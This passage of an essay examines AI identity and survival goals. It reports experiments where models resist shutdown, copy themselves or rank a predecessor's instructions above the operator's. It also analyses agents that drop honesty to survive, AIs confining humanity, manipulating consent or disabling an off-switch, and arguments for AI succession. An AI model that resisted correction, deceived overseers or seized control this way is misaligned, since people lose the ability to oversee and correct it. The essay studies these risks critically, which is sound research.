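| What "I" refers to | When it ends | Rejection by untrained models | Rejection by models with this definition | Reported rise |
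|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (the exact trained parameters) | No copy exists | 53% | 71% | 45 points |
| Instance (this running process) | The process stops | 29% | 62% | 52 points |
| Family (the whole model series) | The series has no members left | 39% | 82% | 27 points |
| Goal (the outcome it works towards) | No system pursues it | 69% | 69% | 8 points |
| Preferences (its stable dispositions) | Nothing has them | 97% | 91% | 24 points |

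Hao and Ho describe the rises in the last column as changes from the untrained models, but the averages of their results for each model don't match this. The rises are much closer to the gap between models trained on one definition and models trained on the other four. This matters for goals and preferences because untrained models already defended their preferences almost every time, so training couldn't raise that rate much. Training on other definitions lowered it. For example, models that had learned to identify with their family rejected a change to their preferences only 41% of the time.

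The definitions therefore mostly changed what the models protected, without making them more protective in general. Resistance fell for 14 of the 20 combinations in which the change left the model's defined self intact. But models that identified with a single running process also became more likely to resist the end of their series, even though this was no threat to them by their own definition. One of the untrained models, gpt-oss-120b, declined to answer most of these questions, so its rejection rates are based on few answers.

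The training did not include any statement that ending was bad, so the models must have got that idea elsewhere. Imitation of human attitudes to death would explain it. If so, even a neutral description of a model can give it something to apply those attitudes to.

A few words in a prompt may affect whether a model resists shutdown. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes tests in which OpenAI's o3 resisted less when researchers told it to let "the machine", rather than "yourself", be shut down. Models that already resisted did so more often after reading that the computer held the only copy of them.

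### Copies and successors

Hao and Ho next told the models about another deployment with the same weights, memories, goal and preferences. They asked each model whether that deployment was the same individual as itself, and whether it would let that deployment take over while its own was shut down and deleted. For comparison, they offered an unrelated system as the replacement. They also asked whether the model would approve an unneeded extra copy of itself or of an unrelated system.

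| What "I" refers to | Calls an identical copy "me" | Accepts replacement by the copy | Accepts replacement by an unrelated system | Approves copying itself | Approves copying an unrelated system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No definition trained | Under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% | 0% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Family | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% | 19% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% | 16% |
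| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% | 25% |
| Instance | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% | 13% |

Models that identified with their weights usually refused deletion, but usually agreed to it if the same weights were running elsewhere. They behaved much as Parfit would recommend. Models that identified with one running process refused in both cases, since either would end the process.

Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because some models act to avoid shutdown. Arbel and colleagues warn that the promise will have the intended effect only if the goals belong to the weights. If a model took itself to be a single conversation, preserving its weights would not give it less reason to avoid shutdown.

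The results on copying are less clear. The average approval rate roughly tripled for the four definitions that allow more than one self. But Google's Gemma approved copying itself 69% of the time before training, and 12% or less after training on any of the five definitions. Models also became more willing to copy unrelated systems, so part of the rise had nothing to do with a wish to multiply.

In another test, a model had to configure a more capable successor before its own retirement. Untrained models almost always chose a separate individual that would follow the operator. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences trained the successor to see itself as their continuation in 43% to 48% of cases. In another 8% to 17%, they told the successor to put the old model's instructions above the operator's. Hao and Ho say that training a successor to see itself as a continuation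 went against the operator's instructions. But the operator had left that decision to the model, and such a successor could still obey. Putting the old model's instructions first is more worrying, though it was rarer.

When the models could adjust a successor's training data, they gave extra weight to their own definition of "I" in 67% to 88% of cases. They also nearly always wanted the successor to keep their family, goal or preferences. Hao and Ho took this as evidence that the models wanted to continue themselves. But untrained models kept their preferences just as often, and three of the models made broadly similar choices when the successor belonged to an unrelated system. The models may just think that successors should resemble their predecessors.

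These were all hypothetical multiple-choice questions, and the models had no tools for copying anything. Hao and Ho trained each version only once, on a small set of answers built from templates, and haven't tested whether the effects would last through further training. The study shows that a definition of "I" can change what a model says it would protect, but not that a model would break out of a computer to protect it.

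### Why an agent protects its goals

Even if designers settle what is supposed to survive, an agent that can rewrite itself might stop wanting it to survive. Omohundro thought such an agent would normally keep its goals, and Bostrom called this goal-content integrity. An agent protects its present goals because its future self is more likely to achieve them if it still has them. For the same reason, Gandhi, in a thought experiment, refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people.

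*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proved that this is true only of some agents. In the paper's model, an agent can change its goal at any step. Its choice depends on which goal it uses to judge the future and whether it anticipates that a new goal would change its behavior.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Considers how its behavior would change? | What it does |
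|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | No | Adopts a goal that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | No | May change itself by accident, since it sees no difference |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Yes | Makes only changes that serve its present goal equally well or better |

Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it type a command that replaces its goal with one that gives full marks whatever happens. Suppose the program now expects half marks on average. If it judges the future by the goal it will have then, it expects the command to double its score, so it types it. If it judges the future by its present goal, it leaves that goal alone, because after the change it would have no reason to win games.

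Everitt and colleagues worried that the hedonistic program might, in the worst case, be one that "only cares about surviving". It has nothing left to achieve except to make sure that nobody restores its old goal. They noted that it might instead be indifferent to being switched off, but did not say when to expect each outcome. As with AIXI, much depends on the value that the agent's goal assigns to being off.

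The realistic agent avoids this trap, but it will resist if its designers try to correct a mistake in its goal. If they meant the goal to improve as the agent learned more, it may keep the early version. Everitt and colleagues also assumed that the agent knows what each change to itself would do, but real systems often won't know this.

### What a survivor would give up

Suppose a realistic agent has survival as its highest good but also values honesty. Because it admits its faults, people are slightly more likely to switch it off, which raises its yearly hazard from 1% to 1.25% and cuts its expected lifespan from 100 years to 80. If it can edit itself safely, it should remove its honesty. It should also remove its kindness, curiosity or loyalty to its makers if any of these makes it less likely to survive. If people start deleting agents that lie, it should become honest again, but only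 for as long as they keep checking.

An agent that put survival first would keep that goal fixed while everything else about it changed to suit its circumstances. People who trusted its character would be relying on traits it meant to keep only while they were useful. Unlike an agent that valued survival as one good among several, it couldn't decide that honesty was worth giving up twenty years of expected life.

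Which changes an agent would accept to survive depends on what it counts as itself. If it identifies with its preferences, losing its honesty is a partial death, so it has a reason to refuse. But it would also resist people trying to correct a bad preference. If it identifies with its exact program, like Orseau and Ring's survival agent, it can't accept even an upgrade that would save it. If it identifies with its family, it can adapt to almost anything, but its descendants may have any values. Goertzel's imagined future self, merged with another mind after ten billion years, could be a complete success by this last standard.

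An agent that wants to survive might also have to give up that goal in order to survive. Suppose that people can read an agent's goals and usually delete systems that want to survive. Suppose also that the agent identifies with its family, which has a 40% chance of lasting a century if the agent keeps its survival goal and a 90% chance if the agent erases it. By its own standard, the agent should erase the goal. The proof by Everitt and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because they assumed that the world doesn't react to an agent's changes to itself. Bostrom made a similar exception for agents whose goals others can see. A survival goal is therefore secure only if having it helps the agent to survive, or if the goal is part of what has to survive.

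An agent could also keep the word "survive" but change what it means. A hedonistic agent that judges its survival by its future definition of "I" could redefine itself as matter in general and never worry about survival again. A realistic agent would see that this redefinition does not protect what it now calls "I".

### Survival by legal definition

Parfit accepted that the law might need answers about identity where none exist. We could decide that an audio system is still the same one if its new parts cost less than half its original price, but he called such answers "mere decisions". Arbel and colleagues propose a decision of this kind for AI agents.

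Their main concern is liability. An agent may work as a swarm of copies, use models from several companies and disappear when the job is done, so a court can't easily tell what to punish. They give the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both are happy as long as one of them succeeds, Anna can take all the punishment while Betty keeps the profits. The law therefore has to treat AIs as one agent when they share goals and as separate agents when they don't.

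Arbel and colleagues think a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, could do this without anyone having to inspect the AIs' goals. Humans would own it and AIs would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An AI with the company's cryptographic key could act for it and give other AIs limited permissions, such as spending up to $100. If an AI shared the key with a system that had different goals, it could lose the company's money, and with it the computing power both systems run on. Careful AIs would therefore share control only with systems they trusted, and careless companies would go bankrupt. Over time, each surviving company should act more like a single agent.

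The company would then be what survives. Its owners could replace every model inside it without ending it, and dissolving it would count as a shutdown even if the weights still existed. Arbel and colleagues see precision as the advantage, because "survival is defined legally" and anyone can check whether a company still exists. They admit that this isn't a complete solution, since an AI may also care about its own existence apart from the company's.

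A court can decide what counts as the agent, but it can't make an AI agree, though training might. The models in Hao and Ho's study often came to protect what a definition named, so a model could perhaps learn to identify as the company. If it also wanted above all to survive, it would have a reason to fight the company's dissolution and could use the company's money to do so. It would also have a reason to replace any model in the company, including the one making the decision, if another would keep the company going longer.

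The threat of losing money may deter such an AI, but only until a court decides to dissolve the company. Arbel and colleagues also argue that a model that secretly copied its weights elsewhere would gain little, because weights without computing power are like "DNA in a test tube". That is true of weights that are merely stored, but a copy that could steal computing power would not need a company to pay for it.

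## Could the survival of humanity be a safe goal for an AI?

If an AI that wants its own survival is dangerous, designers could instead give it the goal of keeping humanity alive. Most people share that goal, although in *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports meeting people in San Francisco who wouldn't mind if something better replaced us. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes a statement, widely endorsed by senior AI researchers, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Extinction is also permanent, whereas people who survive other disasters can try to repair the damage. *Epistle to the successor*, a letter to a future AI, adds that an AI that expects to learn much more should keep humanity around in case it later discovers new reasons to do so.

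Survival also looks easier to specify than happiness or justice, because counting living people can establish whether humanity has survived, while philosophers have disagreed about justice for more than two thousand years. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) would make humanity's continuation an "absolute principle" for AI agents, and Bryan Johnson hopes that "Don't die" could unite people and machines. These are good reasons for an AI to care about human survival, but not to make it the AI's only goal.

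### A safe and confined civilisation

A powerful AI whose only goal was to keep humanity surviving as long as possible could leave people free to travel, experiment and build what they like. It could also watch everyone, close the laboratories and decide who may go where.

| | Free civilisation | Confined civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction per century | 1% | 0.1% |
| Expected duration | 100 centuries | 1,000 centuries |
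| Chance of lasting 1,000 years | 90% | 99% |
| Chance of lasting 10,000 years | 37% | 90% |

The AI will choose confinement whichever of these measures its designers gave it. Making it care less about the distant future would narrow the gap, but it would still place no value on freedom, so even a tiny reduction in risk would be enough for it to choose confinement. The AI would also resist being switched off. If the risk went back up to 1% without it, humanity would lose 900 centuries of expected life, so the AI would have a strong instrumental reason to survive even though it placed no value on itself.

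*Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* acknowledges this problem, citing the film *I, Robot*, in which machines protect humanity by restricting its freedom. But calling the principle of protecting humanity absolute makes the problem worse, because then nothing can outweigh the principle.

The best reply is that free people invent things that make them safer. If the free civilisation's risk of extinction started at 1% per century and halved every century, it would have a 98% chance of surviving for ever, while the confined one would eventually die out if its risk stayed at 0.1% per century. So the AI should leave people free. But their freedom would depend on the AI's forecast of how useful their research would be, and an AI that was better at research than they were could do the work itself and keep them confined.

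### Obeying the letter of the goal

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined an AI that pursues its goal of making people smile by paralysing their facial muscles into permanent grins. He called this "perverse instantiation", meaning that the AI meets the stated criteria in a way its makers never wanted. Bengio and colleagues compare it to people obeying the letter of a law but not its spirit, and warn that more computing power can turn a small ambiguity into a large problem. "The survival of humanity" is ambiguous about how many people have to survive, how to measure their survival and who counts as human.

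Suppose humanity counts as surviving as long as 10,000 people are alive. The AI could keep 1,000 of them in each of ten deep shelters and refill any shelter that failed. If each shelter had an independent 10% chance of failing in a given century, the chance of all ten failing in the same century would be one in ten billion. The AI would have no reason to protect the other eight billion people, and since some of them might build a weapon that could reach the shelters, it would have a reason to get rid of them. Designers could avoid this by having the AI maximize the total years people live, but then it would try to fill the Earth with as many people as it could feed.

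The measure also determines which risks the AI would forbid. Suppose settling other planets has a 2% chance of killing everyone at once, but otherwise permanently halves the confined civilisation's risk. An AI that judged by the chance of surviving for 1,000 years would ban settlement, while one that judged by the chance over 10,000 years would require it, and neither would need to consider whether anyone wanted to go.

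The goal also depends on who counts as human. If any descendant of present people counts, the AI could breed people who were docile, resistant to disease and incapable of building a weapon. A definition based on today's human DNA would rule that out, but it might also rule out some gene therapies, and it would still allow the AI to keep everyone unconscious. A very loose definition would not require living people. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, records the argument that machines could carry human knowledge and DNA into space as a time capsule, preserving something of humanity even if everyone on Earth died.

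People who say they want humanity to survive may not agree about this either. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) describes an interview in which the investor Peter Thiel hesitated for a long time when asked whether the human race should survive. He then said yes, and explained that he wanted technology to transform people radically, into immortal creatures.

Designers could close these loopholes one at a time by requiring that there be billions of people and that they be conscious, free and recognisably like us. But each requirement protects something people value besides survival, and the goal would no longer be simple.

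### What one missing value can cost

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* that leaving out a single human value could ruin the future. He imagined a mind that had almost all our values but never got bored. It might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A second mind wanted to feel that it had made discoveries and helped its friends, but didn't care whether it really had. A third made real discoveries but placed no value on conscious experience, so nobody was there to enjoy them. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky concludes that an AI that directly wants something simple won't behave acceptably. An AI that wanted only human survival would lack nearly all our values, not just one like the minds in his examples.

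How much is lost when an AI's goal leaves out a value depends on how values combine. *Better Futures*, a series of essays from Forethought on what would make the future good, discusses treating value as a product of factors. If survival, freedom, consciousness and variety each score 0.8 out of 1, and an AI raises survival to 1 by cutting freedom to 0.1, the product falls from about 0.41 to 0.06.

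| How the values combine | Before | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the four scores | 0.80 | 0.68 | 16% |
| Product of the four scores | 0.41 | 0.06 | 84% |

The product seems closer to the truth for consciousness, since freedom and variety are worth little if nobody experiences them. The product is less obviously right for variety, because a repetitive life can still be fairly happy. Yudkowsky said that not every omission would be disastrous.

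His argument also applies best to an AI that pursues its goal as far as it can and decides the future alone. A weak AI that wanted only human survival might just be a good adviser on asteroids and pandemics. If people kept control of their own future, they could supply the values the AI lacked.

### Weaker versions of the goal

Designers could give human survival a smaller role. Four versions would handle the choice between freedom and confinement as follows.

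| Version | What the AI would do |
|---|---|
| Constraint: its own actions must not add to the risk of extinction | Leave people free |
| Threshold: humanity must have at least a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years | Leave people free, since their chance is 90.4% |
| One value among several: each century counts according to how good it is | Confine people if a confined century is worth more than a tenth of a free one |
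| Approval: it may protect humanity only by means people accept | Confine people only if they agree |

The constraint works here because it covers only the AI's own conduct. If the AI also had to stop other people from adding to the risk, it would again have to watch everyone. Even the narrow version has to allow small risks, because almost any large project slightly changes the chance of extinction. It also doesn't specify what the AI should do, so much depends on the AI's other goals. An AI whose goal was to make paperclips could respect the constraint and still take most of the Earth, provided it left a reserve where enough people could live.

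An AI that has met a threshold can pursue other goals, but the number matters a lot. If the threshold were 95% instead of 90%, the AI would have to reduce the risk to about 0.5% per century, which might require some confinement. It could also never be certain that it had met the threshold, so it might keep taking precautions to be slightly surer, like Bostrom's maker of 32 paperclips.

Treating survival as one value among several is closest to what most people believe, and to Frick's view that humanity is worth sustaining because of its capacities. But the confined civilisation lasts ten times as long, so if every century counts equally, confinement would be justified even if life there were only 11% as good as life in the free one. If each century counts 1% less than the one before, life in confinement would have to be about 55% as good. The designers would therefore have to get both the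 value of freedom and the discount rate right.

Requiring approval lets people refuse a plan without first explaining to the AI everything wrong with it. However, if survival is the AI's only final goal, their refusal is an obstacle, and the AI has a reason to frighten or mislead them until they agree. To avoid this, the AI would have to care about honest consent for its own sake. Designers would also have to decide what the AI may do in an emergency, when there is no time to ask, and whose consent it needs, since a majority might vote to confine a minority.

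I think combining the constraint with the approval rule is the most promising option, because neither requires the AI to decide how people should live.

### Preserving people's options

Researchers have recently worked out a related goal in detail. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose that an AI should protect and increase people's power, by which they mean the ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. The AI doesn't need to know which goals people actually have. For each possible goal, it estimates *C*, the probability that the person would achieve it if she had that goal, with a discount for delay. Her power, in bits, is

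power = log₂(sum of *C*² over all possible goals)

A person who can reliably choose between eight outcomes has 3 bits of power, as she would under empowerment, the similar measure that Christov-Moore and colleagues used. But this formula also penalises unreliability, so if each attempt would succeed only half the time, she has 1 bit. When the AI adds up power across people, it gives extra weight to those who have least. Designers can make this weight so large that no gain to a thousand people with one bit each would justify taking away one person's last choice between two outcomes.

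Heitzig and Potham haven't yet tested such an AI, but they worked out mathematically how it would behave in some simple situations. It would avoid offering people more options than they could handle. It would ask them to confirm an order before doing something irreversible, and in one example, where people make mistakes 10% of the time, it would ask once. It would usually let people pause it. But in most cases it would disable a button that destroyed it, because people would then lose its help permanently. So even a goal that is entirely about human power can give an AI a reason to resist permanent shutdown. Heitzig and Potham also warn that it might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them cooperate.

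An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), concluded that such a goal might be safer than having an AI maximise utility directly. But the choice between freedom and confinement is a hard test for such a goal. Suppose each person has 10 bits of power when free, 5 bits when confined and none after extinction, which is permanent. If we set the formula's weights for inequality and risk to 1, each century carries a penalty of 2^(−bits), which is about 0.001 for a free century, about 0.03 for a confined one and 1 for a century after extinction.

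| How much each century counts relative to the one before | Expected penalty if free | Expected penalty if confined | What the AI favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.83 | 0.40 | Confinement |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.06 | Freedom |

In the first row, the AI would favor confinement even if it reduced the outcomes people could reliably bring about from 1,024 to 14. The formula is designed to prevent people from losing all their power, which extinction would cause. An AI with this goal would at least take into account what confinement did to people, but a patient one might still impose it.

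The AI also has to count everyone's options. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) built simple grid worlds containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes, and trained the assistant to increase the user's influence over what happened next. In 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the conditions, the bystander ended up with less influence than under a comparison assistant, for example because a box now blocked the way. The assistant had no goal of harming the bystander, and more capable assistants didn't always do more harm. An AI that protected only the options of one country's citizens could similarly reduce everyone else's. Heitzig and Potham's formula includes all humans, but they acknowledge that it may become hard to say who counts as human.

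### Life, intelligence or complexity

A goal such as "preserve life" avoids the problem of defining humanity, but an AI could achieve it without keeping humans alive. A planet covered in bacteria would satisfy Mautner's measure, which counts only living mass. *Evolutionary Success* (2023) asks whether we would be happy to call a species a success if it kept expanding by using up its environment and destroying its competitors. Few people would, but a goal of making life last wouldn't rule out that kind of expansion.

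"Preserve intelligence" is no better for us, since an AI could satisfy it by replacing people with smarter machines. What "preserve complexity" would protect depends on how we measure complexity. One standard measure is the length of the shortest program that could reproduce something exactly. Random digits score highest because no shorter program can reproduce them, so a warehouse of hard drives filled with random data could count for more than a warehouse of books.

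Yamakawa and Matsuo, in *Life revolution scenario*, follow the broader approach to its conclusion. They assume that all life shares the goal of "survival of information", and argue that those who control powerful technology need a common goal to avoid destructive conflict. They think a society of digital beings would serve this goal better than humans do, because it could create individuals as needed and use fewer resources. They therefore want humans to hand over control, and would consider the goal achieved if the information that survived included information about life on Earth, including humans. They admit they haven't proved that life has this goal and say they assume it because they see no promising alternative, which is a weak reason to give up control of the world. The scenario also shows that a broader goal can leave humans unprotected, since it requires only information about them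 to survive.

### Would a worthy successor be good enough?

Some people would accept this result if the machines were good enough. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, calls such a machine a "worthy successor". He defines it as more capable and intelligent than the whole human race, better at surviving, and "(subsequently)" of greater moral value (quoted in TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*). On his podcast, he interviews scientists about which minds would "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity" (page for The Trajectory's *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*). According to Shapiro's *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), Faggella believes that we have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

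The case for this view starts from the plausible idea that people matter because of what they can feel, understand and do, not because of their species. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Richard Sutton as saying he doesn't think there is "anything sacred about human DNA". If machines had far richer lives than ours, it would be hard to deny that they mattered at least as much.

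The word "subsequently" in Faggella's definition seems to make moral value follow from capability, intelligence and the ability to survive. That is doubtful, because the civilisation Bostrom imagined in 2004 has all three but contains no conscious beings. The title of The Trajectory's interview with the cosmologist Martin Rees, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, includes consciousness as a condition. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* adds that AIs would be easier to accept as successors if they were clearly many distinct individuals. But nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines, and if people stepped aside for machines that weren't conscious, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

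Even if the machines were conscious and wonderful, it wouldn't follow that humans should disappear. Sutton compares AIs to children and asks whether parents would want a button that could turn a child off. Most wouldn't, but they also don't think they should die because their child is more intelligent. If the machines were as good as Faggella hopes, they could presumably let humans live alongside them. People alive today would also have a strong claim to be consulted about whether humanity should be replaced.

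A commenter on *Alignment and succession*, a critique of this view, replied that the view's opponents have a problem too. If they say that everyone should pursue their own desires, then AI researchers may pursue theirs by building powerful machines, and the machines may pursue theirs by taking over. This is a good objection to people who defend humanity only out of loyalty to their own side. But one can also object to extinction because it would kill billions of people who want to live, which is equally a reason not to exterminate conscious machines.

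Lavazza and Vilaça defend a more limited idea of succession. In *Human Extinction and AI* (2024), they argue that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them. They add that if a disaster such as an incurable virus brought us close to extinction, an AI successor might preserve and hand down that value. This is compatible with a strict rule against causing extinction, as long as the successor's builders don't come to see preventing extinction as less urgent.

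A milder proposal, often called handover, would keep humans alive but let AI direct their future. Teslo objects that people would be kept comfortable but would no longer decide the direction of their civilisation. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, says the idea is common among people who work on AI safety but extremely unpopular with the public. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has denied supporting it. An AI whose only goal was human survival would have no objection to a handover, and might insist on one if people made riskier decisions than it did.

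Forethought has published a case for handing decisions to AIs that would revise their values through careful reflection, because permanently fixing something close to present human values would probably lose almost all possible value. That is a good argument against preserving humanity exactly as it is, but people can also revise their values. And if reflective AIs reached a terrible conclusion, people who had given up control couldn't overrule them. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), Mowshowitz says that not building superintelligent AI is the only plan he knows of that avoids a handover and is less bad than one.
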